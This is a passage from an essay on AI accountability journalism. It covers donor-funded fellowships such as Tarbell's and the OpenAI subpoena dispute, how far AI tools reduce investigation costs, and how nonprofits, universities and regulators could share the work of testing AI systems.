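Donors who worry about AI's dangers also pay for reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career journalists to work in newsrooms for several months. Host newsrooms have included *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge and NBC News. The center's donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risks, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation that manages much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

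In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow reported for NBC that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of the company, and that the non-profits considered this intimidation (NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025)). The Future of Life Institute was among the groups in the story. Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) says OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but not about the reporting. NBC then added a note about the connection.

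Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving also said it was not involved in coverage decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* acknowledged that host newsrooms check fellows' stories like any others, but argued that the funding gives the donors' concerns a much larger audience.

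OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection, and NBC should have disclosed it from the start. The connection doesn't make the story wrong, since others can check whether a subpoena exists. But Crosson's answer covers only part of the problem, because a donor can affect the news without editing any stories, by paying for more reporters on one subject. Money from people worried about advanced AI may produce many stories about chatbot companies and few about welfare formulas.

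Tani noted that some fellows had written positively about AI and others had criticised both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, to which Coefficient Giving has ties. That is some evidence against a simple bias. He still advised editors to think twice about taking reporters from a funder with a strong view on the subject. His employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

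OpenAI's grants raise the same problem, that a funder may influence which subjects reporters choose. Newsrooms can reduce this problem by disclosing every funder beside the story and by taking money from several donors who disagree with each other. If they refused all grant money, AI investigations would be left mostly to a few rich newspapers, which have licensing deals with AI companies and lawsuits against them.

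### Whether AI tools make investigations cheaper

Software can take over some of the slowest parts of an investigation. When *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* was looking for doctors who had committed sexual misconduct, it used machine learning to search over 100,000 documents from regulators and pick out roughly 6,000 that probably described such cases. If a reporter needs five minutes per document, that cuts the reading from about 8,300 hours to 500. Without the software, the newspaper might not have attempted the story.

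In a June 2026 review of 44 studies, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation concluded that AI tools speed up tasks such as data processing but don't reduce the overall labour of an investigation. Each investigation tends to need its own tools, so a newsroom can rarely spread the cost of building them over many stories. Reporters also have to check what the software produces, and some newsrooms have abandoned tools for spotting anomalies because they were unreliable.

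The review also describes a "cost disease" in which AI raises productivity much more in advertising and public relations than in investigative reporting. Those industries can pay more for people who write and analyse data well, so newsrooms must match the higher wages or lose staff. An investigation can therefore become more expensive relative to other work even if reporters finish it slightly faster.

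Many of the studies date from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since become much better at programming and analysis, so the savings on data work are probably larger now. But if data work makes up 30 percent of the cost of an investigation, a tool that did all of it for free would still leave the other 70 percent. That remainder includes work no software could have done, such as persuading Laura Reiley to share her daughter's chat log or getting Sweden's benefits agency to answer a records request.

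AI tools may help most with testing other AI systems. Researchers working with the Dutch magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* set up fake TikTok accounts and used an AI model to imitate a user's behaviour. TikTok's software inferred the invented users' interests within seconds and began promoting eating disorder content within minutes. A program like this can repeat a test hundreds of times, so it is much more likely to catch a rare failure than a reporter typing by hand, but it can also get the accounts banned faster.

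A newsroom that relies on a company's AI tools may find it harder to investigate that company, which could see the reporter's files, change the price or withdraw the service. CNTI gives a comparable example from the war in Iran, when the satellite firm Planet Labs, at the US government's request, restricted images that newsrooms had used to verify strikes. Reporters can reduce the risk by running a downloadable model on their own computers, especially for leaked documents, but this takes technical skill that small newsrooms often lack.

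### What other organisations could take over

Nonprofits and government agencies can do much of the routine testing, sometimes better than newsrooms. Few newsrooms could match the 4,000 prompts that Common Sense Media's institute ran on teenagers' accounts. Universities are well suited to statistical audits, and European law lets approved researchers apply for internal platform data that reporters can't get. Leaving this work to these institutions would give reporters more time for the work only reporters can do.

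These organisations have their own conflicts of interest. Common Sense Media takes money from some of the companies it rates, and academics who study platforms may depend on those platforms for data. Universities also tend to work slowly, so a study published two years after a test may describe a chatbot that no longer exists.

Government testers can also demand records and attract legislators' attention, but they are poorly placed to expose a system their own government bought. An official finding may change nothing if few people hear about it. Sweden's benefits agency kept using its fraud model for seven years after its supervisor criticised the model, and stopped only after the reporters' story helped prompt an inquiry.

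Leaks are the part of this work that other institutions would find hardest to take over. Frances Haugen could take documents to a regulator, but many employees have no legal protection for doing so, or don't trust the authorities to act. Many American states let journalists refuse to name a source, a protection that academics and campaign groups often can't count on. A source also needs someone who can check the documents, withstand legal threats and publish within weeks. Newsrooms with experienced editors and lawyers can do this, but the ability is among the most expensive for them to maintain.
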